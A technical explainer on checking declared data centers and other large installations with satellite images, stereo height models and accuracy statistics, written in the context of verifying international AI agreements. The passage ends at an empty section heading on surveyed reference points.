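# Verifying data centers and other large installations with satellite images and height models

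## What satellite images can check about a large site

Satellite verification means comparing what an owner or government claims about an installation with images taken from orbit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has its own image analysts for this work. Researchers now apply the same methods to data centers, the large buildings full of servers where companies train and run AI models. The approach is appealing largely because analysts don't need access to the site, which is why a proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies on remote sensing as an independent check of declared facilities.

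### One claim, taken apart

Suppose a government declares that it has a data center at certain coordinates, with one hall 12 m tall and 100 MW of IT power. IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Satellite images can check some of these claims much better than others.

| Part of the claim | What images contribute | What the analyst must add |
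|---|---|---|
| Existence | Direct view of the building | The date of the image |
| Position | Direct view, once the analyst has tied the image to the ground | The ground height; for tight tolerances, known points nearby |
| Footprint | Direct measurement of length and width | The pixel size, and an allowance for walls that appear to lean |
| Height | Measurement from two images | The level of the ground at the foot of the wall |
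| Stage of construction | Direct view of cleared land, foundations, steel, roof | Images from several dates |
| Equipment | Direct view of whatever stands outdoors or on the roof | Knowledge of what such equipment looks like |
| "It is a data center" | Inference from the equipment and layout | Comparison with known sites, permits, company statements |
| "It has 100 MW" | Inference from the size and number of cooling units | A model that turns cooling capacity into power |
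| Operation | Weak signs in optical images, better ones from other sensors | Repeated observation |
| Chip type, workload, user | Nothing direct | Documents, informants or inspection |

Even the check in the first row can mislead, because an image records the ground on one day and online map services often display old images. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), which compared listed addresses with overhead images, warns that the images can be out of date and that an address may belong to a different building on the same campus. An empty field at the stated address is therefore a reason to check the image's date and the surrounding area before calling the claim false.

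Optical images also cannot show equipment under a roof, such as processors, racks or indoor chillers, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. Pictures taken before the roof goes on, however, may show enough of the foundations to suggest how many rows of racks the owner plans. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers satellite images unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers.

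Published estimates of the chips at a site usually rely on evidence other than satellite images. Epoch AI, a research organization that maintains a public database of AI data centers, estimates IT power from visible cooling equipment. Unless it has specific hardware details, it then infers the likely chips from who owned which chips around the opening date. It also says that a site's user may remain unknown even after everything else has been worked out.

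Satellites can give partial evidence of whether a site is operating. Cars in the parking lot suggest that staff are there, but little else. A site that burns gas for its electricity may produce exhaust that can be detected from space, and *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) measured such exhaust with a satellite instrument. Thermal sensors measure emitted heat, which can help show whether a site is running, but cloud often blocks their view, and their pixels range from 100 m on the older Landsat-8 to 3.5 m on the commercial HotSat-2. Radar satellites send out their own microwaves, so they can follow construction at night and through cloud. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) lists both radar and optical imaging as ways to observe building activity.

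### From a pixel to a point on the ground

An optical satellite image is a grid of measurements of reflected sunlight. Its ground sample distance (GSD) is the width of ground that one pixel covers. A hall 200 m long spans 20 pixels at a GSD of 10 m, enough to notice it, and about 670 pixels at 30 cm, enough to count objects on its roof. In a raw image, the pixel width varies with the tilt of the sensor and with the terrain, so vendors quote the average as a nominal value.

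A satellite image with small pixels can still show a site in the wrong position. The satellite flies hundreds of kilometers up, and Mundy and Theiss (2021) note in *Error Propagation in Satellite Multi-image Geometry* that a pointing error of a few millionths of a radian can move the image by meters on the ground. From 500 km, looking straight down, an error of four millionths of a radian shifts the whole image by 2 m without making it any less sharp.

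There is a more basic difficulty, which would remain with perfect pointing. A pixel corresponds to a line of sight, a ray that runs from the satellite down to the Earth. Every point along that ray lands on the same pixel. One image therefore fixes a position only if the analyst already knows the height at which the ray meets the surface. If the ray comes down at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical and the assumed height is wrong by $\Delta h$, the horizontal position is wrong by

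$$d = \Delta h \,\tan\theta .$$

When a satellite views a site at 20 degrees from the vertical, an analyst who treats the roof of the 12 m hall as ground level will place its edge 4.4 m too far from the satellite. The same displacement makes tall buildings seem to lean in satellite images. To correct it, analysts use a height model to move each pixel to its proper place, which produces an orthophoto. If the model includes only bare ground, the terrain is positioned correctly but the roofs are still displaced.

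The link between ground and pixel comes as a formula supplied with the image, the sensor model. Most commercial vendors use rational polynomials, and the abbreviation RPC stands for their coefficients. The model takes latitude $\varphi$, longitude $\lambda$ and height $h$ and returns a column and a row:

$$\text{column} = \frac{P_1(\varphi,\lambda,h)}{P_2(\varphi,\lambda,h)}, \qquad \text{row} = \frac{P_3(\varphi,\lambda,h)}{P_4(\varphi,\lambda,h)},$$

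where each $P$ is a cubic polynomial with 20 coefficients. The formula runs from the ground to the image, and an analyst usually wants the reverse. Mundy and Theiss describe the trick: choose two heights, find the ground position that matches the pixel at each of them, and draw the line through the two results. That line is the ray.

Any errors in the satellite's recorded position and pointing carry over into the sensor model. Small pointing errors act almost like a sideways shift of the entire image, so shifting it back largely corrects them. The analyst measures the shift using ground control points, which are features, such as a road crossing, whose coordinates are known from an independent source. The correction is the difference between where the model predicts the crossing will appear in the image and where it actually appears.

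The analyst should test the correction on check points, which are known points held back for that purpose. The points used to make the correction are not a fair test, because it was fitted to them. The Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Geospatial Positioning Accuracy Standards* (1998), a US government standard, calls for at least 20 check points, from a source more accurate than the product and separate from the data used to make it. A fenced site in a foreign country may have few surveyed points. Analysts then take points from reference data, meaning an existing map, orthophoto, height model or set of laser heights, and the result can be no more accurate than that data.

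### Heights from two images

A second image taken from another direction supplies the missing height. The analyst finds the same roof corner in both images, draws a ray from each, and takes the point where the two rays cross (in practice, where they pass closest to each other). That point gives the corner's latitude, longitude and height. Two images that can be used this way are called a stereo pair.

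How far a rooftop shifts between two images depends on its height and on the base-to-height ratio, which is the distance between the two viewing positions divided by the satellite's height. With a ratio of 0.5, a roof 12 m above its surroundings shifts about $12 \times 0.5 = 6$ m relative to the ground, or 20 pixels at a GSD of 30 cm. If the analyst misplaces a corner of the roof by one pixel, the height is off by $0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6$ m. When the two lines of sight are nearly parallel, the ratio is small and the same mistake causes a much larger height error.

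Software repeats the matching for nearly every pixel and produces a dense cloud of points. Mundy and Theiss name the usual causes of failed matches as surfaces without texture, shadows, and places hidden in one of the two images. Many data halls have wide, white, featureless roofs, which are hard to match. More image pairs help fill the gaps, and a common way to combine them is to take the median height for each spot.

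Before merging several images, analysts run a bundle adjustment, which jointly corrects the images' sensor models so that matching points line up. This also averages out some of the errors in the individual models. But if the models share a bias and the adjustment uses no reference points with known positions, the images will line up with each other and still put the site in the wrong place.

The output is a surface model (DSM), a grid that assigns one height $z(x,y)$ to each cell, whatever happens to be on top there: roof, tree or bare soil. A terrain model (DTM) gives the bare ground alone. The height of the hall is the difference between the two,

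$$h_{\text{hall}} = z_{\text{DSM}}(\text{roof}) - z_{\text{DTM}}(\text{foot}),$$

and both heights have to refer to the same zero level. The terrain model takes judgment, because no optical image shows the ground under a finished building. An analyst can interpolate from the open ground around the walls or use a model from before construction, but bulldozers may have levelled the site in the meantime. A surface model also has nothing to offer about the inside. With one height per cell, it cannot distinguish a hall with one floor from a hall with three.

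### How large is the error?

The coordinates in the declaration and the 12 m in the declaration call for different kinds of accuracy. Absolute accuracy is the error against true Earth coordinates. Relative accuracy is the error between two points in the same product. If a surface model sits 3 m too high everywhere, every elevation in it fails the absolute test, yet the hall still comes out 12 m tall, because roof and ground carry the same mistake and the subtraction removes it. Errors that differ from point to point do not cancel. If roof and ground have independent errors with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_g$, the height of the hall has

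$$\sigma_h = \sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_g^2}.$$

ASPRS (2024), the current edition of the American Society for Photogrammetry and Remote Sensing's accuracy standards, replaced the term "relative accuracy" with "data internal precision", which it applies to the vertical quality of height data. Image vendors still use "relative accuracy". For instance, UP42's *Positional accuracy* uses it for how well features line up with each other within one image.

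Two numbers summarize most accuracy statements about satellite products. CE90 is the horizontal radius within which 90% of errors fall, and LE90 is the vertical distance within which 90% of errors fall. For unbiased errors that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\text{LE90} = 1.645\,\sigma, \qquad \text{CE90} = 2.146\,\sigma .$$

The second formula also holds only if the east and north errors are independent and have the same $\sigma$. Its factor is larger because a point can be off in both directions at once. The chance that a point falls within a radius $R$ of its true position is $1 - e^{-R^2/2\sigma^2}$, and setting this to 0.9 gives $R = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln 10} \approx 2.146\,\sigma$. A quoted accuracy of 5 m CE90 therefore means a standard deviation of about 2.3 m along each axis, with one point in ten falling outside the 5 m circle.

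Suppose, for illustration, that the measured elevations of the roof and the ground each have an independent vertical error of $\sigma = 0.5$ m. The height of the hall then has an error of $\sigma_h = 0.71$ m and an LE90 of about 1.2 m. A measured height of 12 m would be consistent with a declared height of 11 m or 13 m, but hardly with 15 m.

Accuracy reports often give a different quantity, the root-mean-square error (RMSE). To get it, square the differences at the check points, average them and take the root. It combines scatter and bias:

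$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{bias}^2 + \sigma^2 .$$

RMSE can replace $\sigma$ in the formulas above only when the bias is zero. Suppose a set of positions scatters by 1 m along each axis around a point 5 m east of the truth. The standard deviation alone would give a CE90 of 2.1 m, but nearly every position is more than 3 m off. ASPRS therefore treats the standard deviation as a measure of precision, not accuracy, and says biases should be removed before a product is assessed.

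Mixed conventions also cause errors, because some reports give the RMSE for each axis and others give the combined horizontal value, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ when the two axes have equal RMSE. The factor for converting the combined value to CE90 is 1.5175, according to the Federal Geographic Data Committee's 1998 standard. Using the per-axis factor of 2.146 instead overstates CE90 by 41%. The standard reports accuracy at the 95% level, with factors of 1.960 for height and 2.448 for horizontal position. ASPRS has since dropped the 95% figure and reports RMSE alone, so comparing two products often requires a conversion.

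CE90 describes errors over many points, usually over many images. Within one uncorrected image, most of the error is a shift that all points share. Correcting that shift with a reference point therefore improves a hall's coordinates much more than measuring twenty of its corners and averaging the results.

### Declared and undeclared sites

The discussion so far has assumed that someone supplied the coordinates. A declared site is an installation whose operator or government has stated its location and nature, and the analyst's job is to test that claim. The analyst learns from the declaration where to point the satellite, what dimensions to expect and often which date matters. If the owner reports a finished roof and a later image shows open foundations, the report is wrong, whatever the building is for. A declared capacity of 100 MW is harder to refute, because an estimate from cooling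 equipment must differ from that figure by a wide margin before it counts as evidence against the owner's claim.

Finding an undeclared site is harder than checking a known one. The analyst must search a region, or even a country, for a few relevant buildings among many warehouses and factories. Fine detail doesn't help until the analyst knows where to look, and nothing in the results shows that a site was missed. The Federation of American Scientists considers optical images poorly suited to identifying data centers from scratch, because the buildings can be too generic. Epoch AI treats discovery as a separate phase and relies heavily on news, company announcements and other databases. It uses satellite images in this phase mainly to search areas that a text source has already narrowed down.

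Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) make the same division in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how treaties on AI could be enforced. They separate the control of known facilities from the detection of hidden capacity, and argue that detection fails first as the amount of computing that matters shrinks. Smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more ordinary buildings of that size to rule out. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not law or politics.

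Nuclear safeguards already divide the work in a similar way. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a system in which IAEA inspectors visit declared facilities, while satellite images and open sources help reveal undeclared ones. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), images will also probably help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Once a search finds a candidate site, the analyst measures it with the same tools as a declared one, but has no owner's figures to check.

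## Choosing the images and the angle between them

An analyst first chooses images of the site, and that choice limits the rest of the analysis. No software can recover a fan smaller than a pixel or ground that the images don't show.

### Resolution for each task

The Federation of American Scientists matches the visible parts of a data center to the GSD an analyst needs:

| Task | GSD needed | Usual source |
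|---|---|---|
| Spot cleared land and a site perimeter | 10 m | Sentinel-2, a European satellite program with free images |
| Identify halls, substations, generators and cooling towers | 50 cm | Commercial images; some are free to view on Google Earth Pro |
| Count the small fans on air-cooled chillers | better than 30 cm | The sharpest commercial images |

A fan 1 m across is two pixels wide at 50 cm per pixel and a little over three at 30 cm. WorldView-3, a commercial satellite with pixels of about 30 cm, is right at the limit for this task.

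Coarse images can still show that work has begun. At a data center site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, a Sentinel-2 image from October 2024 showed a perimeter and a dark line across the soil. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was the start of a paved road.

An image's advertised pixel size can be smaller than the size the satellite recorded. *Generation and Quality Assessment of Stereo-Extracted DSM from GeoEye-1 and WorldView-2 Imagery* (Aguilar, Saldaña and Aguilar, 2013) used six images of the Spanish coast, all delivered with 0.5 m pixels. The satellite had recorded one of them at 0.54 m in one direction because it was pointed well away from the vertical. Resampling an image to smaller pixels adds no detail, so it is better to check the collected ground sample distance (GSD) in the metadata.

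### Date, light and price

Clouds and smoke block optical images. Suppose each pass over a site independently has a 30% chance of a clear sky. Five passes then give an 83% chance of at least one clear image, but only a 47% chance of at least two, which a stereo pair from separate dates requires.

A wall of height $h$ casts a shadow of length $h/\tan e$ on level ground, where $e$ is the sun's elevation. When the satellites took the Spanish images, the sun stood at 70.5 degrees in July 2011 and at 48.4 degrees in late September 2010, so a 12 m hall there would have cast shadows of 4.2 m and 10.7 m. Long shadows hide equipment beside a wall but make some objects easier to recognize, such as the thin steel frames of a substation. The season also matters, because trees in leaf cover the ground and crops change its height and color.

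Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and a recent sharp image often costs hundreds to several thousand dollars in total. Customers can buy an existing image from the archive or order a new one, called a tasked image. Only archive images can show foundations that a roof now covers. Tasking lets the analyst choose the date and viewing angle, which free map services don't allow.

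### Access to images during the 2026 Middle East war

Sometimes the images are not for sale. After the United States and Israel began striking Iran in late February 2026, the US company Planet Labs delayed new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. It soon extended the delay to two weeks and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Vantor, the other large US provider, limited who could order new images or buy old ones in parts of the region. Both companies said at the time that no government had ordered these steps.

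By April, Planet had told customers that the US government had asked image providers to withhold images indefinitely, as AFP reported in ETV Bharat's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026). The company applied the hold retroactively to images taken since March 9 and released exceptions case by case. US law allows the government to restrict any US-based operator of high-resolution imaging satellites in this way for reasons of national security or foreign policy. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit, said in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that this appeared to be the first restriction on such a large region.

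Access seems to have opened and closed again since then. In July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet was restoring its Middle East images. In November, Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) cited a New York Times report of new pressure on satellite companies. Later that month, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet was limiting images at Washington's request, including those of Gaza and southern Lebanon. The restrictions may become more formal. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry.

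Planet's restricted area included the Gulf states, and therefore the Ajman site, although the company said the limits were meant to protect allied forces and civilians. An analyst who depends on one country's companies can lose sight of a site for months. It helps to buy baseline images early and to have a second supplier under another government. Kevin O'Connell, whom NEWSru.co.il identifies as head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said China could easily provide images of the same areas. But an analyst who buys from a rival government also has to ask whether the images are genuine.

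### How the angle sets the height error

The precision of heights from a stereo pair depends heavily on the convergence angle $\theta$, the angle at which the two lines of sight meet on the ground. In a symmetric pair, each line of sight leans $\theta/2$ from the vertical, on opposite sides. A satellite at height $H$ is then a horizontal distance $H\tan(\theta/2)$ from the point directly above the site each time, so the base $B$ between the two positions gives

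$$\frac{B}{H} = 2\tan\frac{\theta}{2}.$$

A roof at height $h$ shifts by $h\tan(\theta/2)$ in each image, in opposite directions. The total shift is therefore $p = h \cdot B/H$. If the matching software measures that shift with an error of $m$ pixels, the error on the ground is $m \times \text{GSD}$, and dividing by the ratio turns it into a height error:

$$\sigma_h = \frac{m \times \text{GSD}}{B/H}.$$

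With a GSD of 0.3 m and a matching error of half a pixel, the formula gives:

| Convergence angle | Base-to-height ratio | Height error $\sigma_h$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7° | 0.10 | 1.5 m |
| 15° | 0.26 | 0.57 m |
| 28° | 0.50 | 0.30 m |
| 45° | 0.83 | 0.18 m |
| 60° | 1.15 | 0.13 m |

These figures cover matching error alone. Errors in the sensor models come on top, although most of them move roof and ground together.

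The formula agrees fairly well with measurements. One of the Spanish pairs had 0.5 m pixels and a ratio of 0.55, so the formula predicts 0.45 m for a half-pixel error. Aguilar and colleagues measured a scatter of about 0.4 m on flat ground. Real pairs are rarely symmetric, but $2\tan(\theta/2)$ is still within 0.05 of the listed ratio for all 15 pairs in their study.

An analyst can work out the convergence angle before buying anything. The metadata give the satellite's elevation above the horizon, $\alpha$, and its compass direction, $\beta$, as seen from the site. For two images,

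$$\cos\theta = \sin\alpha_1 \sin\alpha_2 + \cos\alpha_1\cos\alpha_2\cos(\beta_1-\beta_2).$$

The angle between two images depends on the satellite's compass direction from the site as well as its angle from the vertical. Two images taken 25 degrees from the vertical form a 50-degree pair if the satellite was on opposite sides of the site. If it was in the same direction both times, the angle is zero and the pair gives no heights.

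### Where a wide angle fails

The widest possible angle, which seems best from the table, works on open ground but not among tall buildings. Poli and Caravaggi (2012), in *Digital surface modelling and 3D information extraction*, built surface models of eight cities for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In their models, the corridors between tall buildings came out wrong because the buildings hid the ground.

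The loss is easy to estimate. Take two halls of height $h$ with a gap of width $g$ between them, running across the direction from one viewing position to the other. Each image misses a strip of ground at the foot of one wall. Both images show only a width of

$$g - h \cdot \frac{B}{H}.$$

Between 12 m halls standing 15 m apart, the strip of ground visible in both images is 9 m wide at a base-to-height ratio of 0.5 and 3 m wide at a ratio of 1. Between 60 m towers at a ratio of 0.5, no ground is visible in both images if the gap is narrower than 30 m. These strips matter because a hall's height is measured from the ground at the foot of its wall.

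A wide angle also makes the two images look less alike. One shows the north wall of a building and the other the south wall, and rooftop equipment covers different parts of the roof. Matching software compares small patches of the images, so it fails more often. The more slanted image is also coarser. In a pair over Kathmandu, the GSD was 0.47 m in the image taken 7 degrees from the vertical and 0.75 m in the one taken at 34 degrees. Aguilar and colleagues found that the share of successfully matched points in towns fell as the angle grew, while the angle made no difference on flat, unchanged ground.

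A third image, taken from nearly overhead, recovers much of the hidden ground. Satellite operators call this tri-stereo. In the example of the two 12 m halls, with a ratio of 1 between the outer images, each slanted view misses 6 m of ground at the foot of one wall. The overhead view shows the whole 15 m gap, and the opposite slanted view shows the missing strip, so every point in the gap appears in at least two images. Heights in those strips are less precise, because the overhead image has a ratio of only 0.5 with either of the others, which doubles the height error. The roofs can still be measured from the outer pair at its full ratio.

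### Pairs taken on purpose and pairs from the archive

Modern imaging satellites can turn while they fly, so a satellite can take a stereo pair by photographing the site looking forward, then photographing it again looking back a minute or two later. In that time the shadows barely move, and little changes besides the traffic. Archives hold few such pairs, because most customers want single images.

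Stereo methods once depended on these special collections. Mundy and Theiss trace the change to the discovery that software can turn any two overlapping images into a stereo pair if both come with rational polynomial sensor models. An archive of 50 such images therefore contains 1,225 possible pairs. The sensor model gives a line of sight for every pixel, whichever satellite took the image. Within a small area these lines are almost parallel, so a simple linear camera model can replace the polynomials, which makes the images easy to align.

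Most of those pairs are poor. The Spanish study found that the time between two images affected the share of matched points more than any other factor. Pairs taken at least 295 days apart did worst, mainly because of farmland. Plants grow, shadows move with the sun, and bare soil in one image may be concrete in the other. Where the images differ in these ways, software finds no match or a false one. A false match is worse because it produces a believable but wrong height.

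Han, Wang and colleagues (*State of the Art in Digital Surface Modelling*, 2020) used a simple rule to choose pairs from 50 WorldView-3 images of a site in Argentina. They kept pairs with convergence angles between 5 and 45 degrees, dropped any with an image taken 40 degrees or more from the vertical, and used the five remaining pairs whose images were closest in date. The rule had won a 2016 contest run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Even with this rule, one of their same-day pairs failed over large areas because the two images differed in brightness. The lower limit of 5 degrees is also low for measuring heights, since pairs below 18 degrees in Spain had the largest and least predictable vertical biases.

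### Giving better images more weight

Archive images also differ in how accurately the satellite recorded its position and pointing. Mundy and Theiss list pointing errors of 2 millionths of a radian for GeoEye-1 and 23 millionths for the older QuickBird. At the satellites' orbital heights, these errors amount to about 1.4 m and 10 m on the ground. If both images had equal weight, the QuickBird image would pull the result away from the more accurate GeoEye-1 image.

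Their method finds the point $X$ where the lines of sight from many images come closest to meeting, and gives the more accurate lines more weight. Let $d(X)$ list the sideways distances from $X$ to every line, two numbers per line, and let $S$ be the covariance matrix of the errors in those lines. The method chooses the $X$ that minimizes

$$D(X) = d(X)^{T} S^{-1} d(X).$$

If the errors are independent, each squared distance is divided by its variance, and the GeoEye-1 line counts more than 40 times as much as the QuickBird line. The calculation also yields the uncertainty of $X$ in all three dimensions. If the rows of a matrix $\Pi$ hold the directions in which the sideways distances are measured, the covariance of the result is

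$$P = (\Pi^{T} S^{-1} \Pi)^{-1}.$$

The method then shifts every image to agree with $X$, so the overall position of the finished surface model has that same uncertainty. Accuracy specialists call this step error propagation because it carries known errors in the satellites through to the result.

The matrix $S$ also accounts for errors that images share. Mundy and Theiss assume a correlation of about 0.8 between the errors of images from the same pass. Averaging four measurements halves the standard deviation if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. So a dozen images from a single afternoon can look like much stronger evidence of position than they are.

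In a simulation with 17 WorldView-3 images from three passes, weighting halved the volume of the uncertainty ellipsoid. If the reduction is equal in all three dimensions, each axis shrinks by about a fifth. Mundy and Theiss then compared real surface models with laser surveys, without using any known ground points, and the results were mixed:

| Site | Images | Effect of weighting on the overall offset |
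|---|---|---|
| Richmond, Virginia | 44, from five satellites | Fell from 2.0 m to 1.0 m |
| Buenos Aires | 29, all WorldView-3 | No real change, about 1.2 m |
| Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, Ohio | 19, mostly in groups from single passes | Horizontal fell from 2.1 m to 1.7 m; vertical rose from 0.15 m to 0.54 m |

Weighting should help most when the images differ in quality, and Richmond's images varied the most of these three sites. But the Richmond comparison also replaced the older adjustment method, so weighting may not account for all of the improvement. A fourth site, Kandahar, brings the evidence to four offsets, which is far too few to test whether a 90% error region contains the true value 90% of the time.

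To estimate errors that vary from spot to spot, Mundy and Theiss measure how much the stereo pairs disagree at each cell. On a university campus in San Diego, 88% of cells fell within the predicted 90% limits. The predicted errors were too large on smooth roofs and too small at building edges. For a data hall, this suggests taking the height from the middle of the roof.

### From image pairs to a surface model

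The same feature must have the same ground coordinates in both images before they are matched. In the Joint Research Centre's pairs, the positions given by the supplied sensor models differed by about 30 m over flat Panama City and by up to 300 m in the mountains around Kathmandu. Poli and Caravaggi removed this difference by marking road crossings and other shared features in both images. Han and colleagues skipped this correction for a small site, because a small area may have too few good features, and instead aligned the separate surface models afterwards.

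The software then rectifies the pair, which means resampling both images so that every ground point appears in the same row in each. It can then search for each match along a single row instead of the whole image.

Matching assigns each pixel a sideways shift, called its disparity. The most common method, semi-global matching, looks for the set of disparities $\delta$ with the lowest total cost:

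$$E(\delta) = \sum_{p} C(p,\delta_p) + \sum_{p,q\ \text{neighbors}} V(|\delta_p-\delta_q|).$$

$C$ measures how different the two images look at pixel $p$ for a given shift, and $V$ is a penalty for giving neighboring pixels different shifts. On a blank white roof, $C$ is about the same for every shift, so $V$ determines the result. It spreads heights inward from the roof's edges and equipment, which makes the roof look smooth in the height model whether or not it is. Mundy and Theiss run the matching a second time with the images swapped and give less weight to points where the two runs disagree.

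Triangulation turns each disparity into a point in space. A typical pair yields more than a million points. The software sorts them into grid cells and gives each cell a height based on nearby points. Poli and Caravaggi used 2 m cells for images with pixels of about 0.5 m.

Several image pairs give several heights for each cell, and the software has to merge them. One way is to take the median. Mundy and Theiss instead average the largest group of heights that agree with each other. Both methods can miss a new building. If a hall went up in September and most of the image pairs date from before then, the median is the height of the bare ground and the hall doesn't appear in the model. To find the state of a site on a given date, an analyst should merge only pairs from around that date, even if fewer pairs mean more noise.

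Gaps remain in the height model where no image pair produced a height. The software fills them by interpolating from neighboring cells, which is reasonable in the middle of a flat roof but turns a vertical wall into a ramp. Filled cells look the same as measured ones in the finished model, so the analyst needs to keep a record of which cells were filled.

Several open-source programs carry out most or all of these steps, including S2P (the Satellite Stereo Pipeline), NASA's Ames Stereo Pipeline, SETSM, MicMac, and CARS from the French space agency CNES. Han and colleagues tested S2P against two commercial packages on one square kilometer of their Argentine site, after shifting each program's height model to line up with laser data. S2P had an RMSE of 1.48 m, PCI Geomatica 1.49 m and Agisoft Metashape 1.94 m. One test area is not enough to rank S2P and PCI Geomatica, but the result shows that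 an outside group can check a site without expensive software.

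## Fixing where a site is, with and without reference points

Han and colleagues had laser data to align their height models with. An analyst checking a site in another country often has none, so the site's coordinates depend on the sensor model supplied with each image. That is enough for some checks. For example, an image that is off by 5 m still shows whether a hall 200 m long stands at the declared coordinates. An error of a few meters matters more when the analyst compares images from different years, takes ground heights from an older terrain model, or has to determine which side of a boundary a building is on.

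### The sensor model in full

The polynomials in the sensor model don't take latitude, longitude and height directly. Cubing a latitude of 47 degrees and a height of 400 m gives numbers of very different sizes, which leads to rounding errors. The formula therefore first rescales each coordinate to roughly the range from −1 to 1. Huang and Qin (2019), in *Multi-View Large-Scale Bundle Adjustment Method for High-Resolution Satellite Images*, write out the steps. Each coordinate has an offset and a scale, both listed in the file that comes with the image:

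$$\bar\varphi = \frac{\varphi-\varphi_0}{s_\varphi}, \qquad \bar\lambda = \frac{\lambda-\lambda_0}{s_\lambda}, \qquad \bar h = \frac{h-h_0}{s_h}.$$

Each of the four polynomials is a weighted sum of the same 20 terms, $P_k = \sum_{i=1}^{20} a_{k,i}\,t_i$. The terms $t_i$ are all the products of the three coordinates up to third order:

$$1;\quad \bar\varphi,\ \bar\lambda,\ \bar h;\quad \bar\varphi\bar\lambda,\ \bar\varphi\bar h,\ \bar\lambda\bar h,\ \bar\varphi^2,\ \bar\lambda^2,\ \bar h^2;$$

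$$\bar\varphi\bar\lambda\bar h,\ \bar\varphi^2\bar\lambda,\ \bar\varphi^2\bar h,\ \bar\lambda^2\bar\varphi,\ \bar\lambda^2\bar h,\ \bar h^2\bar\varphi,\ \bar h^2\bar\lambda,\ \bar\varphi^3,\ \bar\lambda^3,\ \bar h^3.$$

The two ratios give a normalized column and row, which a second set of offsets and scales turns back into pixels:

$$\text{column} = c_0 + s_c\,\frac{P_1}{P_2}, \qquad \text{row} = r_0 + s_r\,\frac{P_3}{P_4}.$$

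That makes 80 coefficients. Vendors normally set two of them to 1, because multiplying the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number doesn't change its value.

None of the coefficients describes a physical property of the camera. *A Framework for SAR-Optical Stereogrammetry over Urban Areas* (Bagheri, Schmitt and colleagues, 2018) explains one way to compute them. The producer defines a virtual grid of points at several heights above the scene, uses a detailed model of the orbit and sensor to calculate where each point would appear in the image, and fits the polynomials to the results. When Bagheri and colleagues did this for two radar images, the polynomials matched the detailed model to about a millimeter.

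So the polynomials add almost no error. The meters of error come from the satellite's recorded position and pointing angles. *Robust RPC Bundle Adjustment for Multi-Date Satellite Imagery with Season-Invariant Correspondences* (Marí, Masquil and colleagues, 2026) identifies the angles as the main source. If the recorded angles are wrong, the polynomials fit the wrong angles just as closely.

### Shifting and stretching the image

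The standard correction adds a small shift to the row and column and leaves the 80 coefficients unchanged. With several reference points, the shift is the average difference between the marked and predicted positions. If each of $n$ points is marked with an independent error of $m$, the shift has an error of about $m/\sqrt{n}$. Seven points marked with an error of 0.5 m each give a shift with an error of about 0.2 m.

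A constant shift can't correct an error that grows across the image. The usual extension is a linear correction,

$$\Delta\text{column} = m_0 + m_1\,\text{column} + m_2\,\text{row}, \qquad \Delta\text{row} = n_0 + n_1\,\text{column} + n_2\,\text{row},$$

in which $m_0$ and $n_0$ are the shift and the other four numbers let the image stretch, rotate and skew. A shift needs at least one reference point and a linear correction at least three. With exactly three, the linear correction fits perfectly even if the analyst has marked the wrong road crossing. A shift fitted to the same three points would leave a large disagreement at the bad one, which is a good reason to prefer it when points are scarce. Bagheri and colleagues consider a shift sufficient for WorldView-2.

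Some programs instead rotate the satellite's lines of sight slightly, which is closer to the error that arose in orbit. According to Marí and colleagues, this correction can stay more accurate outside the area or height range of the reference points. This would help when a site is on a plateau and all the usable road crossings are in the valley below.

### What the operators state

Operators publish the accuracy of their images before any such correction. Vantor, formerly Maxar, states better than 5 m CE90 for its satellites. Airbus states 3.5 m for Pléiades Neo, its sharpest pair of satellites. A NASA page on Vantor's older WorldView satellites lists figures under 3.5 to 4.0 m, some predicted and others demonstrated.

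The 5 m figure in Maxar's *Accuracy of WorldView Products* applies to images taken less than 30 degrees from the vertical and excludes the effects of terrain. The images an analyst can download may also be less accurate than the satellite's best product. A data sheet from Vantor (2025) gives 8.4 m CE90 for most of the images in its online library.

The exclusion of terrain matters because a wrong height shifts the position in a slanted image. If the height is wrong by 4 m and the satellite was 25 degrees from the vertical, the position moves by

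$$4\ \text{m} \times \tan 25^\circ = 1.9\ \text{m},$$

even if the pointing was perfect. Reference points elsewhere in the image don't remove this error, because it depends on the height assumed at the site itself.

### Ways to do better

An analyst can improve on the operator's figure in several ways, which differ mostly in the access they require.

| Method | What goes in | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
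| Surveyed reference points | GPS coordinates of features visible in the image | Someone on the ground nearby, though not inside the site |
| Existing orthophoto and height model | Features that match between the new image and the orthophoto | A free or purchased product that covers the area |
| Satellite laser heights | Ground heights along the laser's tracks | None beyond a download |
| Points from radar images | Features visible in both the optical and the radar image | A precise radar image, usually purchased |
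| Bundle adjustment alone | Many overlapping images | The images and software |

#### Surveyed reference points

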